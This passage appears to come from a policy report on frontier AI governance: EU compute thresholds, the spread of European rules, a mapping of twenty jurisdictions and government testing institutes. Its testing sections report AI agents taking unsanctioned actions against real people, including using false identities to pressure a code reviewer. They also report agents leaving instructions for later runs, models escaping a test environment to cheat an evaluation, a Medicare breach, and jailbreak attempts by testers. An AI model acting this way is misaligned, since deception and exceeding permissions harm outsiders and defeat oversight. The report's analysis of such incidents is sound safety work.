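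But the postponed rules include some of the Act's most direct protections for citizens against their own governments. They cover AI that police use to identify people and AI that helps decide who receives public services. One of the rules requires certain users of these systems, including public bodies, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before deploying them. For more than a year, the EU will regulate the companies that make frontier models more closely than the agencies that use them on the public. The Act also excludes military and national security uses, where an attempt to seize power with AI would be most likely to start.

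### Does a compute threshold still work?

When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 training operations in late 2023, very few models had reached it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that year, used about twice as many. The threshold hasn't changed since. It now includes old models that are no longer advanced, and better training methods could let new and dangerous models stay below it.

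Kaplan's disclosure is a bigger problem for California than for the EU. A model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train falls outside California's definition but is four times the European threshold. Some of the Claude models he described probably lie between the two. The European threshold still seems to cover most frontier models, but it may not for long. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations in 2026 could be matched by one that took 3 × 10^25 in 2027 and one that took 10^25 in 2028, at which point the presumption would no longer apply. Training compute also doesn't reflect the abilities a model gains afterwards, when a developer gives it better tools or lets it work longer on each task.

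The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary, and mentions better algorithms as a reason. In the official text of 27 July 2026, the figure was still 10^25. Changing it is difficult partly because the two faults require opposite corrections. The number should rise as developers build larger models if the aim is to regulate only the most advanced models of the day, but it should fall if the aim is to regulate every model that could help someone attack a power grid, as that ability comes to take less computation to produce. The Act contains both ideas. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the group as the most advanced models at a given time, or those with an equivalent impact.

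The Commission can also designate individual models that fall below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria, which include compute, the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the training data. The Scientific Panel can start the process by sending a "qualified alert" about a concrete risk, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. California has no comparable way to designate a single model.

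Designation is slower than the presumption. Under the presumption, a developer knows before training that the duties will apply and can plan its tests and security accordingly. The Commission may not learn of a small, efficient model until it is already on the market, and if the developer has published the weights, the duties come too late to contain the model.

A compute threshold is useful for early notice, but it is a poor way to decide which models are dangerous. The EU could improve its rules by adding a test based on the company, such as its total spending on AI research, so that a leading developer could not leave the strictest tier by training more efficiently. In California, some duties already depend on a company's revenue. A company-based test would keep Anthropic and OpenAI under the rules whatever their next models cost to train, but it would miss a small company that builds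 a dangerous model cheaply, so the Commission would still need testers who can recognise such a model.

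## Whether European rules spread, and what other states and blocs have enacted

The AI Act binds companies only when they sell in the European Union, but it could still affect people elsewhere. A developer might follow the European rules for all its customers because that is simpler, or other governments might copy the Act into their own law. Smaller democracies would benefit from either, since few of them could get a frontier developer to accept conditions written for their market alone.

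### How the Brussels effect works

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, gave this process its name. She argued that the EU can set rules for much of the world without a treaty or other governments' cooperation. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, distinguishes the *de facto* Brussels effect, in which companies choose to apply European standards everywhere, from the *de jure* effect, in which other governments write similar laws. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had both effects. Companies such as Apple and Google adopted its standards for their global business, and legislators in California and Brazil drew on it for their own privacy laws.

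Bradford's theory has five conditions:

1. *Market size*: the market is too valuable for companies to give up.
2. *Regulatory capacity*: the government has the staff, expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
3. *Political will*: it wants strict rules.
4. *Inelastic targets*: the people or things it regulates can't easily move away. Investors can shift their money abroad to avoid a rule, but consumers mostly stay where they are.
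5. *Non-divisibility*: companies find it impractical or too expensive to treat the European market separately.

The fifth condition comes down to a comparison. A firm applies one standard everywhere if

*cost of keeping separate versions > savings from weaker standards elsewhere*

where "savings" includes any extra sales that weaker standards would bring. Suppose a European rule makes a developer train its model to refuse more questions about dangerous viruses. A looser version for the rest of the world would earn an extra $40 million a year from biologists who dislike the refusals, but training, testing and running it separately would cost $100 million. The developer would sell the stricter model everywhere. If the looser version earned an extra $300 million, the developer would keep two models and the rule would have no effect outside Europe. These figures are invented, but they show why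 a strict rule doesn't necessarily spread further than a mild one. The stricter it is, the more a company gains by confining it to Europe.

### Whether frontier models fit the theory

The EU meets the conditions on market size and inelastic targets fairly easily. Its capacity is more doubtful because the AI Office has so few evaluators, and the delay to the rules on high-risk uses suggests that its political will has weakened. Most of the disagreement is about whether companies can follow different rules in different markets.

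According to a summary by Schwab and colleagues, Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard, argued in an April 2026 article that AI developers can meet European rules in Europe without applying them elsewhere. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store personal data, and maintaining a weaker system for other countries then made no economic sense. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents, giving European customers full risk assessments and customers elsewhere the minimum that their own law requires. Keeping two sets of documents costs little compared with building the model.

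In an October 2025 article for the ILINA Program, which Schwab and colleagues also summarise, Iradukunda reached nearly the opposite conclusion, expecting the EU's Code of Practice to become the global baseline for companies that sign it. The Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and customising a model for each market is expensive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also thought the Code's safety chapter might shape what the world expects of frontier developers.

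Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than they seem to. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models because European rules may eventually require changes to the model itself. But he thinks the EU can influence practice only if it specifies those changes early enough. Whether a requirement spreads probably depends on which part of a developer's work it affects. The answers below are inferences from how developers build and sell models.

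| Requirement | How a developer could confine it to Europe | Likely to spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights from theft | Keep a less secure copy elsewhere, which would defeat the purpose | Yes |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Ignore the results in other markets | Mostly, because the developer now knows about the danger |
| Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Train and test a second version | Usually |
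| Run a separate filter on questions and answers | Turn the filter off for customers elsewhere | Only if the developer wants it to |
| Send reports to a regulator | Send them only to the AI Office | No |
| Finish a safety assessment before release | Release the model elsewhere first | No |

On this reading, Iradukunda is right about security and trained behaviour, and Christoph is right about reports and the timing of releases. Filters are harder to classify, because developers increasingly use them for the most dangerous subjects and can set them differently for each customer.

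It would be hard to prove that European rules had caused a developer to change its practices. Several developers tested their models for dangerous abilities before the Code existed, and California now requires the largest ones to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. If a company follows the same safety procedure in every country, California law or the company's own policy may be as much the reason as European rules. A developer changing a model for all its customers after a request from the AI Office would be clearer evidence, but the office has had its enforcement powers only since August.

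Documents might still spread if governments made them easy to reuse. Six weeks before writing his more pessimistic article, Christoph (2026) proposed in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that safety evaluations come with a standard summary. It would state which version of a model the evaluators tested, how much access they had, how they tried to draw out its abilities and which dangers they looked for. A Japanese or Australian regulator could then decide whether the European evaluation was good enough without ordering another. If the AI Office accepts reports in any format, each country may design its own format, and a developer could have to prepare five sets of documents for the same model.

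The proposal would reduce the cost of complying in several countries whose governments ask for evidence. It would do much less for people in a country that doesn't ask for any, because a company may have good reasons to withhold a report it has already written, such as protecting trade secrets or limiting what people could use to sue it.

### Few governments have copied the Act

The AI Act has so far led few countries outside the EU to pass similar laws. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had two AI laws resembling the European one, while only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill died after years of controversy, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, leaving the country without a general AI law. Brazil's bill has been before its legislature for more than three years.

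Chile's government wrote a text closely modelled on the AI Act, but academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings, according to one of the experts Schwab and colleagues consulted. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Switzerland relies on the European Act's reach beyond the EU's borders instead of writing its own rules for general-purpose models, according to another expert. Its approach depends on the Act's de facto effect, though Switzerland has no vote on the Act.

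Governments that borrow from the AI Act tend to take its category of high-risk uses, the part that matters least for frontier developers. Schwab and colleagues found that this category had spread, but that only South Korea had adopted anything close to the Act's separate category for powerful general-purpose models.

Crum predicted something like this in 2025. He argued that AI's risks are less certain than those of earlier digital technologies, so governments would try different rules, watch one another's results and copy selectively, which political scientists call *experimentalist governance*. He also doubted that a few large companies would dominate AI as they dominate the internet, and without that dominance European rules would be harder to spread. His doubt seems misplaced for frontier models, which few companies build. But his broader prediction fits South Korea, which took the idea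 of a compute threshold from abroad and set its own ten times as high as Europe's.

### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Schwab and colleagues' August 2026 study is the most detailed account of what middle powers have done. It covers the EU as a whole and nineteen countries. Four are in Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Switzerland), six in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India and Australia), four in the Americas (Canada, Brazil, Peru and Chile), three in Africa (Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa) and two in the Middle East (Israel and the United Arab Emirates). The researchers chose them partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read.

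Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills. They kept documents that defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or that had provisions aimed at risks specific to such models. Losing control of an AI system always counted as such a risk, as did AI helping someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers left out defence and national security because governments often don't publish those rules.

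The researchers then recorded what each provision required, whom it covered and whether it was binding. An AI model, Claude Opus, helped find provisions and propose classifications, which a researcher checked against the original text. When a full search found nothing in an area, they recorded a confirmed absence. In total, they recorded 382 provisions from 101 documents, and 205 confirmed absences. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

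The study divides governance into four areas, which follow a model from before its release until after something goes wrong.

| Area | What the researchers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | A duty to assess large-scale risks | Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions, but 46% of the provisions fall on public authorities; fewer than a quarter require anyone to share the results with a named authority |
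| Evaluation and verification | A duty to test a model or check claims about it | 136 provisions, of which six are binding; 90 provide for self-assessment |
| Prohibitions and detection | Bans, and ways to notice when someone breaks them | 127 prohibitions: 90 on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes; 56% name no way to detect a breach |
| Serious incident reporting | A duty to report serious harm | 27 provisions; ten jurisdictions have none of their own, and only three provisions set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it |

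Governments mostly address the same subjects, but few of their rules have legal force. Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the four areas. Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own, including France and Germany, which rely on EU law.

Very little of the binding law applies to the companies that build models. According to the study's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers, but according to its main text, South Korea does. Either way, at least eighteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the sample have no such duty of their own. Only the EU legally requires model providers to report serious AI incidents, so other governments in the sample may learn about a failure from the news or from the EU.

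Many of the testing rules are also vague. They usually name a type of test but not the result a model needs to pass. Only two documents, one European and one British, mention testing how much a model adds to what people can already do, which is the obvious test for weapons risks. The democracies in the sample also have few rules against losing control of AI. Nearly three-quarters of the prohibitions in this area come from the United Arab Emirates, mostly in ethics guidance.

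Governments mostly give AI work to institutions they already had. The study counted 144 public bodies with some role, of which only 31 were created for AI. Four of those 31 have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two Emirati bodies and a Kenyan office that exists only in a bill. Existing regulators can act sooner because companies already answer to them. A bank that ignores the Emirati central bank's guidance on AI, for example, risks losing its licence. But such a regulator can supervise the bank's use of a model much more easily than it can supervise the developer that trained the model.

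Borrowed rules can also miss new kinds of failure. A duty to report data breaches does not cover a model that gives thousands of people dangerous advice without leaking any data. Since each organisation reports only on its own systems, nobody in the sample is responsible for noticing when the same fault appears in several companies' models.

The study records what documents require, so it cannot show whether anyone obeys them. It describes the law as of 30 July 2026, and its twenty jurisdictions are not a representative sample. Its categories are based partly on the AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. It also relies on translation for documents in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean. Because it counts provisions, a statute with one strong duty scores lower than a guide with ten suggestions. The 22% figure is therefore better evidence that binding rules are scarce than of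 how well any country governs AI.

### South Korea, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom

South Korea has come closest to the European approach. Its Framework Act of 2025 and the implementing decree require companies across the economy, including developers, to assess and manage risks. The strictest category covers only models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, use state-of-the-art technology, and could have severe effects. The compute threshold is the same as California's, so it also leaves out some frontier models.

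South Korea's law also leaves many details to officials. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, calls this the law's main weakness, because companies can't tell exactly what some duties require until the government issues more detailed rules. Neither the Act nor the decree created a channel for reporting serious incidents. The nearest equivalent is voluntary guidance from the financial regulator, which asks financial companies to report AI incidents that could spread through the financial system. In July the government was consulting on a further notice that might fill part of the gap.

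Japan has no binding law aimed at general-purpose models, according to the study. Its main tool is government purchasing. Guidance issued in June 2026 applies only to companies that sell generative AI to the government. They must show that their products meet certain conditions, and have them checked again after a major model update.

That may underestimate Japan's influence over companies. An expert told the researchers that Japanese firms understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of telecommunications, where officials issued general guidance on security and everybody understood which supplier they meant. Similarly, Chile's consumer agency recommended that companies tell people when they are talking to AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves. It is less clear that an American frontier developer would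 respond to such pressure, since it may care about only one contract, while a Japanese supplier has to deal with the same ministry for decades.

Brazil has 18 binding provisions, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but they come from criminal law, election rules and a resolution on AI in the courts. The court resolution is unusually complete, requiring impact assessments and audits, and courts must report serious problems with generative AI within 72 hours. An election rule covers people who distribute synthetic campaign material. Brazil's rules protect democratic institutions directly, which the EU's rules for model providers do only in part, but they don't govern how a company builds a model. Brazil's general AI bill would place duties on providers.

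The United Kingdom has sixteen relevant documents with 44 provisions, more than most of the sample. The twelve binding provisions all come from the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Under British guidance, developers should have procedures for reporting incidents, but they are not required to report any. The country is much better known for testing frontier models, which it does by agreement with the companies.

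Bills drafted in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would go further by imposing mandatory duties on providers, but none had passed by the end of July. Schwab and colleagues observe that countries with smaller AI industries seem to draft stricter rules, though they don't claim to have shown why. One plausible reason is that a government with few AI companies faces less opposition from them while it drafts. It may also have less to offer a foreign developer in return for compliance.

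### What regional blocs can do

Countries with small markets could gain influence by adopting rules together, but most regional organisations cannot pass laws that bind companies.

| Organisation | Members | Main AI instrument | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 27 | AI Act | Binds companies directly in every member state |
| ASEAN | 11 | Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (2024) | Voluntary |
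| African Union | 55 | Continental AI Strategy (2024) | Sets shared aims, which each government pursues through its own laws |
| Council of Europe | 46 | Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Binds states that ratify it, including states outside Europe |

ASEAN's guide recommends how organisations should design and use AI, and a 2025 supplement covers generative AI. Neither comes with a regulator or fines, so a developer that ignores them faces no penalty unless a national government turns them into law. ASEAN's members have very different political systems and usually decide by consensus, so guidance may be the most they can agree on. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes ASEAN as avoiding alignment with either the United States or China. Voluntary guidance suits that position because members can buy from both countries.

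Singapore has done the most detailed work of this kind, and it too has relied mainly on voluntary tools. It publishes methods for testing AI systems, including specific types of attack, but does not require anyone to use them. Neighbours with fewer experts could easily adopt these methods, but they would still need their own legislation to make developers apply them.

The African Union's strategy encourages governments to write national policies, train people and build infrastructure. Progress depends on each country and is uneven. Kenya and Nigeria have the bills described above, while South Africa's draft national AI policy failed in April 2026 before the government adopted it. Schwab and colleagues found no South African rules within the scope of their study.

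According to ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, the African Union and South Africa persuaded the G20 to include *ubuntu*, an African principle often translated as "I am because we are", in a leaders' declaration. ECDPM, a European think tank, wants the African Union and the EU to build a joint framework based on shared values. It could help African regulators obtain evidence and expertise from Brussels, but it would do little to change frontier developers' behaviour unless it led to common conditions for selling AI in African markets.

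### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 and is the only binding international treaty on AI.

States that join the treaty must ensure that AI used by public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess and reduce risks to all three, give people ways to challenge serious violations, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. For private companies, each state can either apply these duties or address the risks by other means, which gives governments considerable freedom over how strictly they treat developers.

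The treaty has broad exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law. It also mostly excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An accident during a developer's internal tests might therefore fall outside the treaty, and outside the AI Act for much the same reason.

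A state that signs the Council of Europe's AI treaty shows support for it, but is bound only after ratifying it. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. It creates no international regulator that could fine a company or inspect a model. The states that join meet to review how they are applying it, and people harmed by AI would mostly have to rely on national courts.

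The treaty also has no provisions specific to frontier models. Schwab and colleagues left it out of their count because it covers AI systems in general and does not mention loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions they reviewed had negotiated or signed it, but none took on a duty aimed at general-purpose models by doing so.

The treaty's reach beyond Europe is also uneven. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate the text. Five were Latin American and the rest were wealthy. No country from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the negotiations had ended. African governments can still join the treaty, but on terms they did not help write.

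The convention is more useful against abuses by governments than against reckless AI development. A citizen whose government uses AI to suppress protests could point to an international commitment as well as national law. That protection is weakest where the police or army can claim to be acting for national security.

### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that campaigners should stop using middle powers to influence how American and Chinese companies develop frontier models. He counts the AI Act as an attempt to do this, although formally it sets conditions for selling in Europe. If a company needs the European market and can't afford a separate product for it, those conditions change how it develops its models everywhere.

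Leicht thinks such laws worked best when few politicians were paying attention. Officials could settle the technical details quietly, and by the time opposition grew, companies had already adapted. AI now gets too much attention for that. Governments treat it as a strategic matter, and the US government watches for foreign rules that restrict American companies. He therefore expects a developer facing a very burdensome European demand to ask the US government for help. He admits that the Code's safety chapter is an effective way to apply the Act, but doubts that Europe gained enough beyond what California's SB 53 provides to justify the effort.

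Leicht also believes these efforts do harm. American opponents of AI regulation can dismiss it as a European import. In middle powers, people who ask their governments to use scarce leverage on a global cause lose influence over more immediate national decisions. He would rather they helped their countries defend against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, and prevent mass poverty if income moves from local workers to American AI companies. He accepts that a country strengthened this way might later influence AI development too.

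The mapping suggests that most middle powers already follow something like his advice, since their rules mainly cover how people and organisations use AI. Schwab and colleagues make the same observation about his argument. Few enacted laws outside the EU and South Korea go against his advice. But the mapping doesn't measure results, so it can't show that rules on use work better.

Europe's experience since he wrote in January 2026 is also inconclusive. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on schedule in August, and OpenAI and Anthropic have answered its questions about incidents. It has not yet fined a frontier developer or ordered one to change a model, so nobody knows whether the US government would intervene if it did, or the Commission would back down.

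Leicht's comparison with California now looks weaker, because the EU's lower compute threshold probably covers some frontier models that SB 53 does not. The Commission can also demand access to a model and test it, whereas SB 53 mostly relies on what developers disclose.

His claim about a backlash has some support, but the evidence favours the alternative less than he suggests. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives reports that ten American technology lobby groups filed 260 complaints with US trade negotiators against rules in more than 40 countries. The largest share concerned limits on moving data across borders, followed by digital taxes and rules on cloud services. Canada was among the main targets despite having no general AI law. A government that gave up regulating frontier models could therefore still face American pressure over its other digital rules. The figures don't show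 how often Washington acted on the complaints.

Leicht's advice suits Chile or Kenya better than the EU. A small country that wrote its own rules for training frontier models would need experts it may not have, and a developer could stop selling there. It could ask for much less and still learn something, for example by requiring developers to share the safety reports they already prepare for the AI Office, with trade secrets removed. Sending an existing report takes a company very little work, so the requirement would give it little reason to leave the market.

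A small country could also send evidence to the EU. Iradukunda suggests that governments keep their own records of serious AI incidents and share them with the AI Office, which can order a provider to reduce a risk. A Kenyan regulator that found a dangerous fault could then prompt action it had no power to take itself. Iradukunda warns that the better-funded partner tends to set the agenda in such arrangements, and the AI Office would still decide whether to assign its limited staff to a fault that mainly harmed Kenyans.

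## What public testing can and cannot reveal

The EU's AI Office can demand access to a frontier model, but most governments need the developer's agreement. Many have set up AI security institutes, whose staff test advanced models and tell ministers what they find. Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but it is much harder to show that one is safe, and hardly any institute can act on a bad result.

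### How Britain's institute works

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. The OECD's entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), attributes the new name to a mandate that covers security as well as safety. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has recruited well despite paying less than private companies. Legally, AISI is a research organisation inside the science department. No statute sets out its powers, so developers decide which models it tests.

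A developer that cooperates usually gives AISI a model before release, with more access than an ordinary customer gets. AISI can switch off some of the filters that block dangerous requests, which lets its staff measure what the model can do. This matters because someone who stole the weights would not face those filters either.

AISI's staff measure a model's dangerous abilities, attack it to find weaknesses, test how well its safeguards hold, and study how much it adds to what people could do without it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. When it refused, they tried again with their own algorithm.

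Developers can use test results to fix problems before release, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's early tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The public sees less, because a full account of how to bypass a safeguard would help attackers. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from its Canadian counterpart that testers should publish their aims and methods but withhold jailbreak details and sensitive data. That seems right, but it makes the most worrying findings the hardest for outsiders to check.

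If the results are bad, AISI can urge the developer to make changes, warn ministers or publish its findings, but it cannot delay a release. Ministers have little more power than the institute, because no British law places duties on the providers of general-purpose models. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026), but they could legally ignore him.

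### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

In July 2026 one of AISI's tests went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that its staff were comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an AI agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. They ran seven models 122 times in total. The agents worked in virtual machines isolated from the rest of AISI's systems, but had open internet access so they could download tools. The staff had switched off the developers' cyber filters.

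In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted nineteen such actions. The table's breakdown by run follows from AISI's figures.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

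In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They were trying to solve the challenge, and some of the methods they found involved real people. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made it appear to the agent that no permitted solution existed. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction.

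Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one in five of its runs, but that is weak evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left instructions online that later agents found and used. Customers cannot buy either model in the form AISI tested. AISI also doesn't know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, so some may have thought the exercise was fictional. The result does show that agents can act this way without anyone asking them to, which was mostly a theoretical concern until recently.

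The incident also exposed weaknesses in AISI's own methods. The first actions took place on 25 July, but AISI had not set up monitoring for the test itself and noticed nothing until 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI admits it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It is now restricting access, adding live monitoring and checking old tests for behaviour it may have missed. It also plans an outside review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Tighter limits will make the tests safer but less realistic, because testers cannot observe how an agent would behave on the internet if it has no access.

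### Why a clean result proves little

If testers get a model to do something dangerous, they have shown that it can. If they fail, a more patient attacker might still succeed, or the same model might manage it later with better tools.

Rare behaviour is particularly easy to miss. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of every thousand. If the runs are independent, the chance that a test of *n* runs shows nothing is

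(1 − 0.001)^*n*

If a model shows a certain behaviour in about one of every 1,000 runs, a test of 122 runs has about an 89% chance of missing it. AISI would need roughly 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If customers ran the model a million times a day, the behaviour would occur about 1,000 times daily. These figures assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, which may be false if it can tell the difference.

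AISI doesn't claim that it can certify a model as safe. Its directors sent de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. A government that treated a clean test result as a reason to stop worrying would be misreading it.

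### How late governments can learn of harm

AISI learned of its July incident within three days because it was running the test. It had told the public by 5 August, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026). Governments have learned of incidents at companies much more slowly, or indirectly.

Also in July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan reports that they did it to cheat on their evaluation. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported his criticism in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers, so it could not have punished OpenAI for failing to report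 the intrusion.

Australia's government waited longer, hearing only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Even a minor breach can reveal a fault that exists elsewhere, and for about three months Australian officials had no reason to check their other systems for it.

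Australia has its own AI safety institute, but testing more models would probably not have brought the news sooner. An institute examines particular models for a limited time, while developers run theirs all year, often before release and out of public view. Governments would also need to require developers to report incidents. In October the British government said it would consider, through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, how companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses. Near misses matter because a duty to report only incidents that had harmed someone would not have covered AISI's own incident in July.

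### The International Network

Ten governments and blocs compare their testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025 after a meeting in San Diego, when Britain became coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name is also more accurate, because members agree on how to measure models but have no joint power to make them safe.

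The Network has run three joint tests:

- In November 2024 members tested a model on two different software platforms, one of them AISI's Inspect, and compared their approaches. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes drew conclusions about testing methods and gave no verdict on the model.
- In February 2025 they examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).
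- In July 2025 they tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks, as the same department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

These exercises led towards common methods. In July 2026 the Network finished its first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers how to choose a test, how to bring out a model's full ability and what records to keep. If British testers give a model ten hours and good tools while Japanese testers give it one hour and no tools, they may reach opposite conclusions about it. With shared methods, Kenya could rely on a British result instead of paying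 for its own test. The Network plans to work next on agents, where the need seems greatest given the July incidents.

The Network's weakness is that the host states take little part. China is not a member, and although the United States is, the published participant lists for the second and third joint tests omit it and name the other nine members. The Network can therefore help its members test models the same way, but it cannot get them access to the models.

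### Why most institutes can only observe

Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and only the EU's could act on its findings. The other bodies include the institutes of Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Australia.

This is partly because a minister can set up a research team inside a department in months, while the power to inspect a company or stop a sale normally needs legislation. Schwab and colleagues see the same order in several countries, which build the capacity to test first and put off requiring developers to submit to testing. Canada, for example, has promised to expand its institute without requiring anything of developers.

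A regulator also needs to know what counts as failing. Few governments have said what result a model must achieve, and the Network's guide is only a few months old. If an institute banned a model based on a method that other experts rejected, the developer would have a good chance of overturning the decision in court.

The last reason is that governments want developers to keep cooperating, and companies have less to fear from a testing body that can only offer advice. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

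### Should testers have more power?

Events in September 2026 weakened the case for relying on goodwill. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) points out that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, so the request may not explain every refusal.

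According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the US government dropped the request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) presents the reversal as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again. But a 17-day gap could easily cover the whole period when a test might still change a release.

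If Britain keeps having to wait for American reviews, it will also depend on how quickly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works. FedScoop reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years. A bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year, though he thinks it needs about $100 million. Some Americans envy the British arrangement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*) that the United States should be able to do what Britain's AISI does, since the frontier developers are American.

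The argument for legal powers is that a voluntary system fails when a government most needs it. A developer with a worrying model has the strongest reason to keep testers away, and an institute that finds a serious danger can do little more than publish its findings.

The argument against giving AISI statutory powers is that it could lose more than it gained. Developers now let it use unreleased models with the filters off, and they help investigate what it finds. If a bad result could lead to a ban, they would have good reason to offer only what the law required. A company might also release its models later in Britain, which is a smaller market than the EU. If Washington ordered a company to refuse to cooperate, a British statute would not remove the conflict.

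Experience so far supports giving public bodies moderate powers. AISI's lack of power did not protect its access in September. In the EU, developers kept cooperating after the AI Office gained its powers, and the Commission could make formal requests when OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered too little about their incidents. Still, a few months of European practice can't show how developers would respond to a heavy fine or a ban.

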